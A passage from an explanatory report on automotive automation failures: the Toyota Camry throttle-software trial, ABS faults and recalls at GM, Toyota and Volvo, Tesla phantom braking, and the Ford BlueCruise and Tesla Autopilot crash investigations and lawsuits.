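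Barr's explanation began with corrupted memory. The main processor ran several programs, called tasks, and its operating system kept a list of which ones should run. In a simplified version with eight tasks, the list might read 11111111. If one bit changes to give 11101111, the fourth task stops while the other seven continue. A stray particle or an electrical disturbance might flip a bit, as investigators suspected might have happened in the Qantas A330's air data unit.

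A software error could have the same effect. A processor uses an area of memory called the stack to keep track of unfinished work. If the stack grows too large, it overwrites whatever is next to it, and in the Camry that included the operating system's data. Toyota had estimated that its software used at most 41 per cent of the stack. Barr calculated 94 per cent, not counting functions that called themselves, which could push the figure higher.

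Toyota's engineers had stored second copies of many important values so that the software could detect when one changed. Barr said they had not done this for the operating system's list or for the final throttle command. NASA had written that the processors' memory could correct a single flipped bit, but Barr testified that the main processor in the 2005 Camry did not have this protection.

One especially important task calculated the throttle angle and also handled cruise control and many of the fail-safe checks. Barr called it "Task X" because the court kept its real name confidential. If it stopped running, he said, the throttle could stay open at the last angle the task had commanded, and the checks that should have detected the failure would have stopped too.

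The processor had a watchdog, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software resets it regularly. In Toyota's design, a routine driven by the processor's clock reset the watchdog. That routine kept running even when a task had died, so the watchdog could miss the death of Task X. The monitor chip could detect a mismatch when the driver pressed or released the brake. Barr testified that if the driver was already braking when the task died, they might have to take their foot completely off the brake before the monitor would act, but few drivers would think of doing that in a car that would not slow down.

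This closely matches the software failure that NASA had described but could not find. NASA had said that the main processor would have to open the throttle while still running the fuel injection and ignition, resetting the watchdog and communicating properly with the monitor. That combination seems less likely if the whole processor is failing than if one task stops and the others continue.

### What the experts demonstrated, and what the jury decided

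The experts' strongest evidence came from tests on real Camrys. Engineers deliberately changed the memory to stop the critical task, and confirmed that the driver lost control of the throttle and that the fail-safes might not end the problem promptly. The tests did not show how often memory became corrupted by itself in ordinary driving.

No one could show that the software failure had happened in Bookout's car. The computer's memory lost its contents when the power went off, the failure could occur without leaving a fault code, and the car's recorder stored no data from before the crash. The plaintiffs had to infer the failure from the crash and the weaknesses in the software. The skid marks suggested that Bookout had tried to stop, although the parking brake alone might have left some of them.

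The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, half to Bookout and half to Schwarz's family. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard for others, which allowed the jury to consider punitive damages. Toyota settled before the jury could set an amount, so no appeals court reviewed the case.

In a civil trial the plaintiffs need only show that their explanation is more likely than not. The jury did not decide how often the software failed or whether it explained other people's complaints, and its verdict did not bind other courts. Two weeks earlier, a Los Angeles jury had cleared Toyota over the death of Noriko Uno in a 2006 Camry, in a case that centred on the lack of a brake override. After the Oklahoma verdict, Toyota began negotiating settlements in hundreds of other cases.

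### How strong the case against the software is

The software theory is a weak explanation for most complaints. Random memory corruption should occur whenever a car is running, so most cases should begin on the open road. Yet 68 per cent of the Toyota complaints with a known starting speed began when the car was stationary or moving at less than 15 miles an hour. That figure may overstate the difference, since a driver cruising at a steady speed might not notice a stuck throttle at once. An electronic fault also would not explain why the brakes seemed to fail in a car park. Neither NASA nor NHTSA found any way for the throttle electronics to disable the brakes, and stored vacuum still assists the driver's first press of the brake pedal.

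The software theory is more plausible for a few long incidents at higher speeds. If the throttle stuck open and the driver pumped the brakes, the car might not stop even though the driver was pressing the correct pedal, as can happen when a floor mat traps the accelerator. NHTSA believed that mats explained these incidents, but it did not have physical evidence from every case.

Barr's testimony also made NASA's study less reassuring. NASA's tools had found no software defect that would open the throttle by itself, but NASA had assumed memory protection that Barr said was missing and a much emptier stack than he calculated. Memory protection and stack space both affected whether a single disturbance could stop a task. If Barr was right, the system was less safe than NASA believed, even if it never caused a crash. Designers of safety equipment have to show that dangerous failures are rare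 enough, and a lack of confirmed crashes cannot show this when the failure may leave no trace.

### The 2014 settlement

Toyota's agreement with US prosecutors in March 2014 concerned the mats and the sticking pedals. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it met certain conditions. Toyota paid $1.2 billion and accepted an independent monitor to review its safety reporting.

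The company admitted that it had misled American consumers about both defects. In 2007 it had persuaded NHTSA to accept a recall limited to the rubber mats in certain models, although its own engineers had found that the pedals of other models could be trapped. After the San Diego crash it assured the public that it had dealt with the "root cause", but it knew that it had not recalled some of the cars most prone to trapped pedals, including the Corolla.

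Toyota had also changed its sticking pedals in Europe and planned the same change in the United States. In October 2009 it cancelled the American change so that NHTSA would not learn of the defect, and it later misled the agency about when it had discovered the problem.

Prosecutors did not accuse Toyota of concealing a fault in the throttle software, and the company did not admit to one. A federal judge dismissed the charge in August 2017, after Toyota had completed the three years.

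## Antilock brakes that released when the driver wanted to stop

In early 2010, while Toyota was recalling cars for trapped and sticking accelerators, owners of its Prius hybrid complained that the brakes faded for a moment when the car hit a pothole or a patch of ice during gentle braking. The pothole or ice triggered the antilock system, which releases the brake on any wheel that is about to lock, and the software did not keep the braking force steady as the system activated.

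Antilock brakes override the driver in normal operation. When a driver brakes too hard for the tyres to grip on ice, the computer reduces the braking force. If a bad sensor or software error makes the computer do the same on a dry road, the driver may feel the same soft or pulsing pedal and cannot easily tell the fault from normal operation.

### How the computer decides to release a brake

A braked tyre grips best when it turns a little more slowly than the car is moving. If it stops turning altogether, it skids, usually grips less and can no longer steer the car. Engineers measure the difference as slip:

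slip = (car speed − wheel speed) ÷ car speed

Wheel speed here means the speed at which a freely rolling wheel would be travelling if it turned at the measured rate. Suppose that a car is moving at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) and one wheel is turning at a rate equivalent to 17:

(20 − 17) ÷ 20 = 0.15

On a dry road, a wheel grips best at a slip of close to 15 per cent. A locked wheel has a slip of 100 per cent.

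A toothed ring turns with each wheel, and a sensor beside it produces a pulse as each tooth passes. The computer calculates the wheel's speed from the pulses. It usually has no direct measurement of the car's own speed, so it estimates this from the wheels, relying mostly on the fastest ones and on how quickly a car can plausibly slow down. It then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Compare each wheel's speed with the estimated speed of the car.
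2. If a wheel's slip is too high, or the wheel is slowing too abruptly, close the valve between the pedal and that brake and open another to let fluid out.
3. When the wheel speeds up again, hold the pressure and then let it rise.

With antilock brakes, the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal firmly, according to Automotive Fleet. In a typical system, a pump returns the released fluid towards the pedal, which makes the pedal pulse. While the valve to a wheel is closed, pressing harder does not increase the brake pressure at that wheel.

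Both speeds in the formula can be wrong. In this example, with invented numbers, the computer releases a brake when slip exceeds 25 per cent:

| Situation | Car speed used | Wheel speed used | Slip | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm braking on a dry road | 20 m/s | 17 m/s | 15% | Keeps the pressure |
| Wheel about to lock | 20 m/s | 8 m/s | 60% | Releases the brake |
| Sensor misses half the teeth | 3.0 m/s | 1.45 m/s (really 2.9) | 52% | Releases the brake |
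| Car speed estimated too high | 4.0 m/s (really 3.0) | 2.9 m/s | 28% | Releases the brake |

In the last two rows, the tyre is gripping well, with a true slip of about 3 per cent. The computer applies its rules to false data and removes braking that the driver needs.

General Motors (GM) has recalled vehicles for both kinds of error. The recall record *Gm/abs module* (2004) describes 65,439 vehicles in which an erratic signal from a rear wheel could make the computer overestimate the car's speed. The antilock system might then start unnecessarily, or run for too long as the car slowed to about 3 miles an hour, adding up to about 11 feet (3.4 metres) to the stopping distance. The other error, a wheel-speed reading that was too low, led to a much larger recall the following year.

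### Rust under the sensors of GM's pickups

Drivers of GM pickups and sport utility vehicles from the 1999 to 2002 model years reported that the antilock system activated as they came to a stop, even on roads with good grip. The fault occurred at speeds between about 4 and 10 miles an hour, according to GM's *Front Wheel Speed Sensor Corrosion* (2008). At those speeds a driver is often a few metres from another car or a wall.

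The cause was rust between the front wheel hub and the sensor bolted to it. A GM spokesman told KSL, a news outlet in Utah, that road grime could get into a plastic piece covering the sensor and lead to salt corrosion. In a bulletin on older models with the same symptom, GM explained that rust and debris could widen the gap between the sensor and the toothed ring. This type of sensor produces a weaker signal when the gap is wide or the wheel turns slowly. A rusty sensor may therefore work well on a motorway but fail to measure the wheel's speed in the last few metres of a stop.

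GM announced the recall in August 2005, initially for about 804,000 vehicles in 14 states that salt their roads in winter. NHTSA had been investigating since April, and its complaint figures show a strong regional pattern:

| Area | Complaints | Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 14 states in the first recall | 840 | 96.2 | 244 | 16 |
| Other salt-belt states and Washington, DC | 81 | 20.3 | 3 | 0 |
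| The remaining 30 states | 168 | 7.0 | 31 | 1 |

Drivers in the 14 states were almost 14 times as likely to complain as those in the 30 states with less road salt:

96.2 ÷ 7.0 ≈ 13.7

This is better evidence of a fault than the complaints about sudden acceleration in Audis or Toyotas were. It is hard to believe that drivers in Michigan mistake the pedals 14 times as often as drivers in Florida, though they may complain more readily. Mechanics could also find the rust and measure the weak signal.

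GM later extended the recall to the rest of the salt belt, bringing the official total to about 1.35 million vehicles. In March 2008 it added 47,276 vehicles that had moved into the affected areas. Dealers cleaned the mounting surface, treated it against rust and greased it, then checked that the sensor produced at least 350 millivolts when the wheel was turned about once a second. GM expected very few vehicles to need a new sensor. The repair restored the sensor's signal but did not change how the computer responded to a faulty signal.

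The recall did not cover GM's older models. The owner of a 1999 Suburban reported in NHTSA's *Vehicle Owner's Questionnaire* (2017) that he was pulling up to a shop in Michigan at 5 miles an hour or less when the pedal went soft, and the car rolled over the kerb and hit the building. He later removed the fuse for the antilock system and found the brakes "perfect". When he put the fuse back, about three stops in four went wrong, and the car travelled 15 to 20 feet further than he wanted. At 5 miles an hour, covering that distance with little braking takes at least two seconds.

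One owner's account is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but his test with the fuse was sensible because it changed only the antilock system. He could have done little at the time, since no warning light had come on and a driver cannot remove a fuse while rolling towards a building. GM told technicians in its bulletin for these models to expect no stored fault code.

### The Prius on a rough road

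The Prius had hydraulic brakes and regenerative braking through its electric motor. In ordinary driving, the computer combined the two. When the antilock system activated, the car switched to the hydraulic brakes alone, because they can control each wheel separately.

The fault was in the switch from regenerative to hydraulic braking, which a Toyota manager said involved a small delay, according to Just Auto. Toyota's *TMC Recalls 4 Models to Correct ABS Software Program* (2010) adds that after a switch at low speed, the driver might get less braking unless they pressed the pedal harder. This could happen even when the sensors were working perfectly, because a wheel that skips over a pothole briefly loses its grip and the antilock system is supposed to respond.

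Many drivers described this fault as sudden acceleration. By early February 2010, NHTSA had received 171 complaints about the 2010 Prius, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Toyota recall to include 2010 Toyota Prius*. All but five involved the brakes, and in most of them the driver had hit a bump at low speed and felt the car surge forwards by itself. A driver who is braking steadily braces against the deceleration, and if it suddenly falls, the body feels much the same change as when the car speeds up. With the news full of runaway Toyotas, a driver could easily mistake a lapse in braking for a surge from the engine.

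Toyota had already changed the software on cars built since late January but had not told existing owners, according to WBUR's *Toyota Says Prius Had Brake Design Problems* (2010). A Tokyo dealership said Toyota had told dealers that the brakes could fail for less than a second. The Japanese transport ministry knew of one crash that drivers' complaints had linked to the brakes, a head-on collision in July 2009 that slightly injured two people. Toyota examined the crash and found no problem with the car.

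On 9 February 2010 Toyota recalled about 223,000 cars in Japan, including the Sai and the Lexus HS250h, which shared the software. Toyota had sold about 400,000 affected cars worldwide. The American recall covered 148,549 cars, according to the recall record *Abs ecu programming* (2010). Dealers reprogrammed the antilock computer, which took about 40 minutes for a Prius.

NHTSA closed its investigation in July because of the recall. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2010) lists 1,427 complaints about 133,459 cars, with 62 alleged crashes, 12 injuries and no deaths. Most complaints came after the publicity, so the total is a poor measure of how often the brakes lapsed. The consistency of the first 171 complaints is more informative, as is Toyota's admission that the software was at fault.

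Toyota and its customers disagreed about how serious the lapse was. A few days before the recall, a Toyota executive said that a driver who pressed the brake hard would have no problem stopping, Reuters' *JAPAN* reported. After the recall, executives told owners to brake firmly and said the trouble came from braking too softly, according to ABC News' *Toyota Recalls Prius, Lexus*. In 2024 Akio Toyoda, who was Toyota's president during the recall, said that the braking distance had increased by only 70 centimetres, according to Toyota Times' *Model Certification Application Investigation Results* (2024). He thought the phrase "runaway Prius" had spread needless alarm.

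His figure is plausible for a short lapse. If a car loses its braking completely for a moment and then recovers it, the extra distance is its speed multiplied by the length of the lapse. At 20 kilometres an hour, or 5.6 metres a second, a quarter of a second costs:

5.6 × 0.25 = 1.4 metres

If half the braking remained, the car would need about 70 centimetres more to stop. A lapse of nearly a second at the same speed could add several metres, so the figure depends heavily on the test conditions. In slow traffic, 70 centimetres can also be enough to hit the car in front. Toyota was right that drivers could recover the braking by pressing harder, which the Suburban's owner apparently could not do. But drivers judge how hard to press by habit, and these drivers had to notice the lapse and correct it within a second.

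### A pulsing pedal and a habit of pumping

Even antilock brakes that work correctly can surprise drivers. Many people never brake hard enough to trigger the system until an emergency. The pedal then shakes and the car makes a grinding noise, and a driver who has never felt this may think the brakes are failing and lift off the pedal. At 20 metres a second, lifting off for half a second adds about 10 metres to the stopping distance.

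Older drivers had also learned to pump the brakes on slippery roads, pressing and releasing the pedal so that locked wheels could turn again. That was good advice for ordinary brakes, but in an antilock system the computer pumps the brakes far faster than a foot can, and a driver who also pumps the pedal removes the pressure the system needs.

In a 1994 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, about half of the owners questioned in North Carolina and over 40 per cent of those in Wisconsin wrongly thought that they should pump antilock brakes. The A300 captain at Nagoya may have made a similar mistake in believing that a pilot could safely push against the autopilot. But drivers who tell an interviewer that they should pump the brakes may still stamp on the pedal and hold it down in an emergency.

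### What happened to the number of crashes

Engineers had shown on test tracks that antilock brakes let a driver steer while braking hard and shortened the stop on many surfaces, so cars with them should have had fewer crashes. To test this for NHTSA, Kahane (1994) compared the crash rates of similar cars with and without the system in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*. A second NHTSA paper, *An Analysis of the Crash Experience of Passenger Cars* (1995), examined whether the mix of crashes had changed, looking at the types that antilock brakes ought to affect.

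The government's first studies found that deaths had gone up in cars with antilock brakes, according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009). The increase was mainly in single-car crashes where the car ran off the road.

NHTSA published a better estimate in 2009. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, drew on crashes from 1995 to 2007, which gave them a much larger sample. They found:

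| Type of crash | Estimated effect of antilock brakes | Confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | Close to zero | Not given here |
| All nonfatal crashes, cars | 6% fewer | 4% to 8% |
| All nonfatal crashes, light trucks and vans | 8% fewer | 3% to 11% |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians | Fewer | 5% to 20% |
| Collisions with other vehicles on wet roads | 12% fewer | 3% to 20% |

An increase in fatal run-off-road crashes cancelled out the lives that antilock brakes saved in other crashes. The brakes were therefore useful, but less so than track tests had seemed to suggest, and any explanation has to account for both the better and the worse results.

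Pumping the brakes and lifting off the pedal explain only part of the results. Both mistakes lengthen the stop, so they should also have worsened the results for pedestrian crashes and crashes on wet roads. Without them, the benefit in those crashes could have been larger, but they do not explain why more cars left the road.

Steering fits the pattern better. When the front wheels lock under ordinary brakes, turning the steering wheel has almost no effect and the car slides roughly straight ahead. With antilock brakes the car still responds, so a frightened driver who jerks the wheel may miss the car ahead and end up in a ditch. This would explain why the figures show fewer collisions with other vehicles and more run-off-road crashes. But ordinary crash records don't show how the driver steered, so the statistics alone cannot confirm this explanation.

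Drivers may also take more risks because they trust the brakes. The best-known evidence comes from a Munich taxi company that ran otherwise similar cabs with and without antilock brakes in the 1980s. Over three years, the two groups had crashes at about the same rate. Observers who rode as passengers, without telling the drivers they were being assessed, recorded sharper cornering and more conflicts with other traffic in the cabs with antilock brakes.

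This was a strong design, because it compared drivers in the same company and city and recorded how they drove as well as how often they crashed. But taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and soon learn what the brakes can do, whereas a private owner may hardly ever feel the system work. American researchers who measured the speeds of passing cars found that those with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at each site, but by too little to rule out chance. Speed is only one kind of risk, and the Munich observers had noticed others. Riskier driving probably offset some of the brakes' benefit among the taxi drivers, but the evidence that it did so among ordinary drivers is weak.

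The question soon lost some of its practical importance. From September 2011, American rules required new passenger vehicles to have electronic stability control, which uses antilock hardware to brake individual wheels and stop a skid. Automotive Fleet noted that the rule would in effect put antilock brakes on every new car, along with a system meant to prevent the loss of control that sends cars off the road.

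### Newer cars: brakes that software can switch off

Rust had corrupted the data in GM's pickups, but the software itself was at fault in two later recalls. In 2024 GM recalled 21,469 electric Cadillac Lyriqs with all-wheel drive. GM's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-589* (2024) describes a fault on dry roads at less than 25 miles an hour. If the antilock system started by mistake and the wheels then moved in a particular sequence, the computer kept releasing the brakes, which might stop working entirely. GM knew of two minor accidents and no injuries. It estimated that 1 per cent of the recalled cars had the defect, and it corrected the software wirelessly if the owner agreed.

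Volvo's brake fault in 2025 was worse. Volvo had sent its cars a software update to fix a rear-view camera that could fail in reverse. According to NHTSA, the update introduced a defect in the brakes of some plug-in hybrids and electric cars.

The defect appeared in a mode with strong regenerative braking, called B mode in the hybrids and One Pedal Drive in the electric cars. According to Volvo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), it occurred only after the driver had coasted downhill for at least a minute and a half without touching the brake pedal. NHTSA gave the time as a minute and 40 seconds. When the driver then pressed the pedal, the brakes might, without warning, get no hydraulic pressure, however hard the driver pressed.

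A driver who used the mode as intended, to limit the car's speed on a long hill, would have had no reason to test the brake pedal until they needed to stop.

Volvo received the first report of the problem on 13 May and reproduced it on 11 June. The next day it decided to warn owners, and on 16 June it launched a recall of 11,469 cars in the United States. It knew of three accidents, none with injuries. Volvo advised owners not to drive until they had installed new software, and to turn off regenerative braking. By 15 July about 1,000 cars still did not have the update.

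## Driver assistance that brakes or changes state unasked

The software faults in GM's Lyriq and Volvo's hybrids could take away braking the driver had asked for. In late 2021, a growing number of Tesla owners reported the opposite problem, which became known as "phantom braking". Their cars slowed sharply on open highways with nothing in front of them while driver assistance was on. This software controls the speed, and sometimes the steering, while the driver watches the road.

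Drivers usually stopped the braking by pressing the accelerator. But doing so can also stop the system from braking for a real obstacle, and a driver who doesn't know this may believe the car will still brake automatically.

### Tesla's unexpected braking

NHTSA opened an inquiry into unexpected braking on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. In a typical complaint, the car slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

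All of this happened with adaptive cruise control on, either alone or as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, the Tesla systems that also steer. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic. Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that works whether or not cruise control is on, and in these cars it comes with a visible and audible collision warning.

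The danger in such a lapse comes mostly from the car behind. A loss of 15 miles an hour is 6.7 metres a second. If a Tesla slows by that much evenly over two seconds and the car behind keeps its speed, the gap between them shrinks by:

½ × 6.7 × 2 = 6.7 metres

When a car brakes unasked at 70 miles an hour, the gap to a driver one second behind shrinks from about 31 metres to about 24. A driver following at 10 metres has about 3 left, and the gap keeps closing until somebody reacts. NHTSA considered the hazard low, partly because the braking had not brought following cars close enough to cause a collision. Its assessment is a fair reading of the reports, but it depends on how closely other people were driving.

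In mid-2021 Tesla stopped combining radar with cameras and began to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA found that some behaviour in Tesla's data matched this change. In February and March 2022 Tesla released software updates to address unexpected braking. NHTSA did not name a definite trigger and wrote that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed.

### What the complaint counts show

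NHTSA had 99 reports by the end of 2021. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the notice that opened the inquiry, gives 354, but the closing document gives 314 for the same date. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for information, there were 758. Owners had sent at least as many complaints in the 11 weeks after the announcement as in all the time before it, even though Tesla was releasing its corrections at the time. The braking problem had probably not become twice as bad. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and press reports.

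The final count was 1,182 complaints, but Tesla had received 25,731 reports, about 22 times as many. As with the Prius, the consistency of the complaints is more informative than their number. Hundreds of owners described the same loss of speed under the same conditions, and their accounts matched those sent to Tesla.

NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may have worked, but owners may also have grown used to the braking, stopped using cruise control or seen no point in complaining again. The inquiry left out newer cars. *NHTSA ODI #11673710* (2025), an apparently unverified owner complaint reproduced on vindecoder.site, describes a 2026 Model Y slowing from 75 to 50 miles an hour in two seconds. To measure an improvement, NHTSA would need the number of unexplained decelerations per mile driven with the system on, for each software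 version.

False automatic emergency braking may be more dangerous because the system is designed to brake hard. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into false braking in Honda's Accord and CR-V, and two years later it extended the inquiry to about three million vehicles. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) lists 69 complaints from another inquiry that ran from September 2023 to December 2024.

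### False alarms against missed obstacles

A car's sensors give uncertain evidence. A radar echo may come from a stopped lorry or from a bridge, and a dark patch in a camera image may be a vehicle or a shadow. The designers have to choose how strong the evidence must be before the car brakes. In this example, with invented numbers, a fleet of cars passes a million harmless objects and 100 stopped vehicles:

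| Evidence required | Stopped vehicles missed | False braking events |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 20 | 100 |
| Strong | 50 | 10 |

Even with the weakest requirement, the software is wrong about only one harmless object in a thousand, but harmless objects are so much more common than real hazards that false braking events outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. With the same sensors, raising the threshold for braking reduces false braking but increases the number of missed hazards. Better sensors can reduce both errors.

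According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the adaptive cruise control on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 miles an hour. A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never detected it moving. Ford was worried that the car might mistake signs and overpasses for stopped vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the speed limit on this function.

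The Mach-E also required less certainty for a collision warning than for emergency braking, which needed strong evidence from the camera and radar together. This is sensible, since a false warning is only annoying, but a late warning is of little use to a driver who isn't looking at the road.

A high threshold for automatic braking is easier to defend if an attentive driver can handle what the software misses. New American rules will rely less on the driver. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, and must at least start braking at speeds up to about 90, including at night.

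### Why a learned trigger is hard to trace

Ford's 65-mile-an-hour limit is a written rule, so an engineer can find it in the software, see why the car did not slow down, and change it. Tesla's camera system depends on neural networks, programs that learn to recognise objects from large numbers of example images. These networks store what they learn in millions of numerical settings, with no separate rule about shadows for an engineer to find and change.

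Suppose such a network detects a vehicle where there is only the shadow of a bridge. Engineers can reproduce the mistake by replaying the recorded images, then edit out the shadow to see whether the vehicle disappears. If it does, the shadow mattered in this scene, but on another road a patch of tar or the angle of the sun might cause the same mistake. Training the network on more pictures of shadows may help, but it also changes settings that the network uses to detect real vehicles, so engineers have to test again that it still detects them.

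Radar measures distance and relative speed directly, while a camera system must estimate them from images. Removing the radar also removed an independent check. But radar produces false alarms too, so its removal does not establish that the cameras caused the phantom braking. Comparing cars from the same model year with and without radar would provide better evidence, because publicity would have affected both groups of owners. NHTSA's closing document does not give separate rates for the two groups of cars.

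### Which mode is the car in?

BlueCruise, Ford's system for steering and speed control, has two modes. In hands-free mode, the driver may let go of the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 miles an hour. In hands-required mode, which works on other roads and at higher speeds, the driver must hold the wheel. The car can switch from hands-free to hands-required mode by itself, for example when the driver accelerates past 80. The dashboard shows a different icon for each mode. In hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds with no force on the wheel, and at 75 miles an hour the car covers about 500 metres in that time.

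A driver who misses the change may keep their hands off the wheel in a mode that requires them on it. A worse mistake is to believe that the car is still steering when it has stopped steering, perhaps because the lane markings have faded. Like the Air Inter captain, the driver would then have to notice a small change on a display when nothing felt wrong.

The NTSB obtained data from one Mach-E that show such mode changes on an ordinary trip. In about ten minutes, the car switched several times between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it alerted the driver to take the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and both times he did so within two seconds. He crashed five and a half minutes after the recording ended, while hands-free mode was on and he was looking at a screen.

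Even drivers who know which mode is active can misunderstand what it does. A 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which could drive without supervision. Of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Tesla's Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The differences may reflect the systems' designs and advertising, or the kinds of people who buy the cars.

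### The two BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72 miles an hour, in a work zone with a limit of 45, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

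Both cars were travelling too fast for adaptive cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle. Emergency braking had no such speed limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect a system of that generation to identify a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake in such conditions. In Philadelphia, the car's combined sensors detected the stopped Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, from about 15 metres away. The camera had not identified a threat, and the radar signal alone was probably not enough to trigger the brakes.

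Ford relied on a camera facing the driver to make sure that somebody was watching the road. It gave a warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the count. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely:

4.8 ÷ (4.8 + 0.2) = 96 per cent

That driver would spend 96 per cent of the time looking elsewhere without getting a warning. The San Antonio driver came close to this. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked ahead for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, mostly because he was looking at the screen showing his route to a charging station. The system still classed him as attentive. It had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but a brief look at the road would have ended each warning.

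In Philadelphia, the driver was apparently holding a phone in line with the windscreen, so the camera registered her as looking at the road. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal limit. It also calculated that, with an unobstructed view, she could have seen the Hyundai for about five seconds at her actual speed and almost eight at the speed limit.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, which it linked to their overreliance on the automation. It listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. It criticised Ford for letting the car in the Philadelphia crash travel so far above the speed limit. It recommended that Ford make its system detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the driver's line of sight, and stop drivers from using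 BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off.

Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism. Ford had set the threshold for stationary vehicles high because the driver was supposed to be watching, but a driver could satisfy its monitor with a glance.

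Such crashes might still be worth accepting if the system prevented more than it caused. The NTSB cited a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that compared Nissans and BMWs with partial automation to similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features. The institute found no reduction in crash rates from the automation and concluded that it was mainly a convenience.

### Pressing the accelerator: the Benavides case

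On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that McGee's foot was on the accelerator and had overridden Autopilot. In a Tesla, pressing the accelerator suspends the cruise control's braking but can leave the automatic steering on. A driver might press it to overtake, or to cancel phantom braking, and feel the car continue to follow the lane. The steering gives no sign that the car will no longer slow down for an obstacle. A driver who was searching the floor would not have seen a message on the dashboard. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

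Both sides could therefore use the override to support their case. Tesla argued that it showed McGee was controlling the speed and was to blame for it, while the plaintiffs argued that he believed the car would protect him because of how Tesla had designed and promoted Autopilot. In a separate investigation, NHTSA had found that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were "insufficient for a driver assistance system that requires constant supervision", and Tesla recalled all cars equipped with it.

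In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which drew on a report by Electrek. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share, the limit would be:

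3 × $43 million = $129 million

The appeal was still pending in the autumn of 2026. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

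In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, left a residential street at more than 70 miles an hour and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. The NTSB reported that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). He may have mistaken the pedal for the brake, as the drivers in NHTSA's petitions on sudden acceleration probably did, or he may have been wrong about what the software would do while he pressed it. The pedal record alone does not show which explanation is correct.

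## What research has found about mode confusion

After a crash, investigators can often establish which mode an automated system was in, but seldom what the operator believed. The Strasbourg commission, for example, could not tell whether the captain had mistaken the mode or the units. Researchers can ask pilots, or test them in a simulator to see whether they know what the automation will do next. They have repeatedly found that even experienced airline pilots misunderstand parts of the automation. Researchers disagree about how dangerous this is, and about how much of it is due to poor attention or poor design.

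### Surveys and a simulator flight on the Boeing 737

The best-known studies concern the flight management system, a computer that pilots program with a route, altitudes and speeds. They can also give it single targets, such as a heading, through the autopilot's control panel. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported a survey, a set of training observations and an experiment, which they also published as journal articles in 1992 and 1994.

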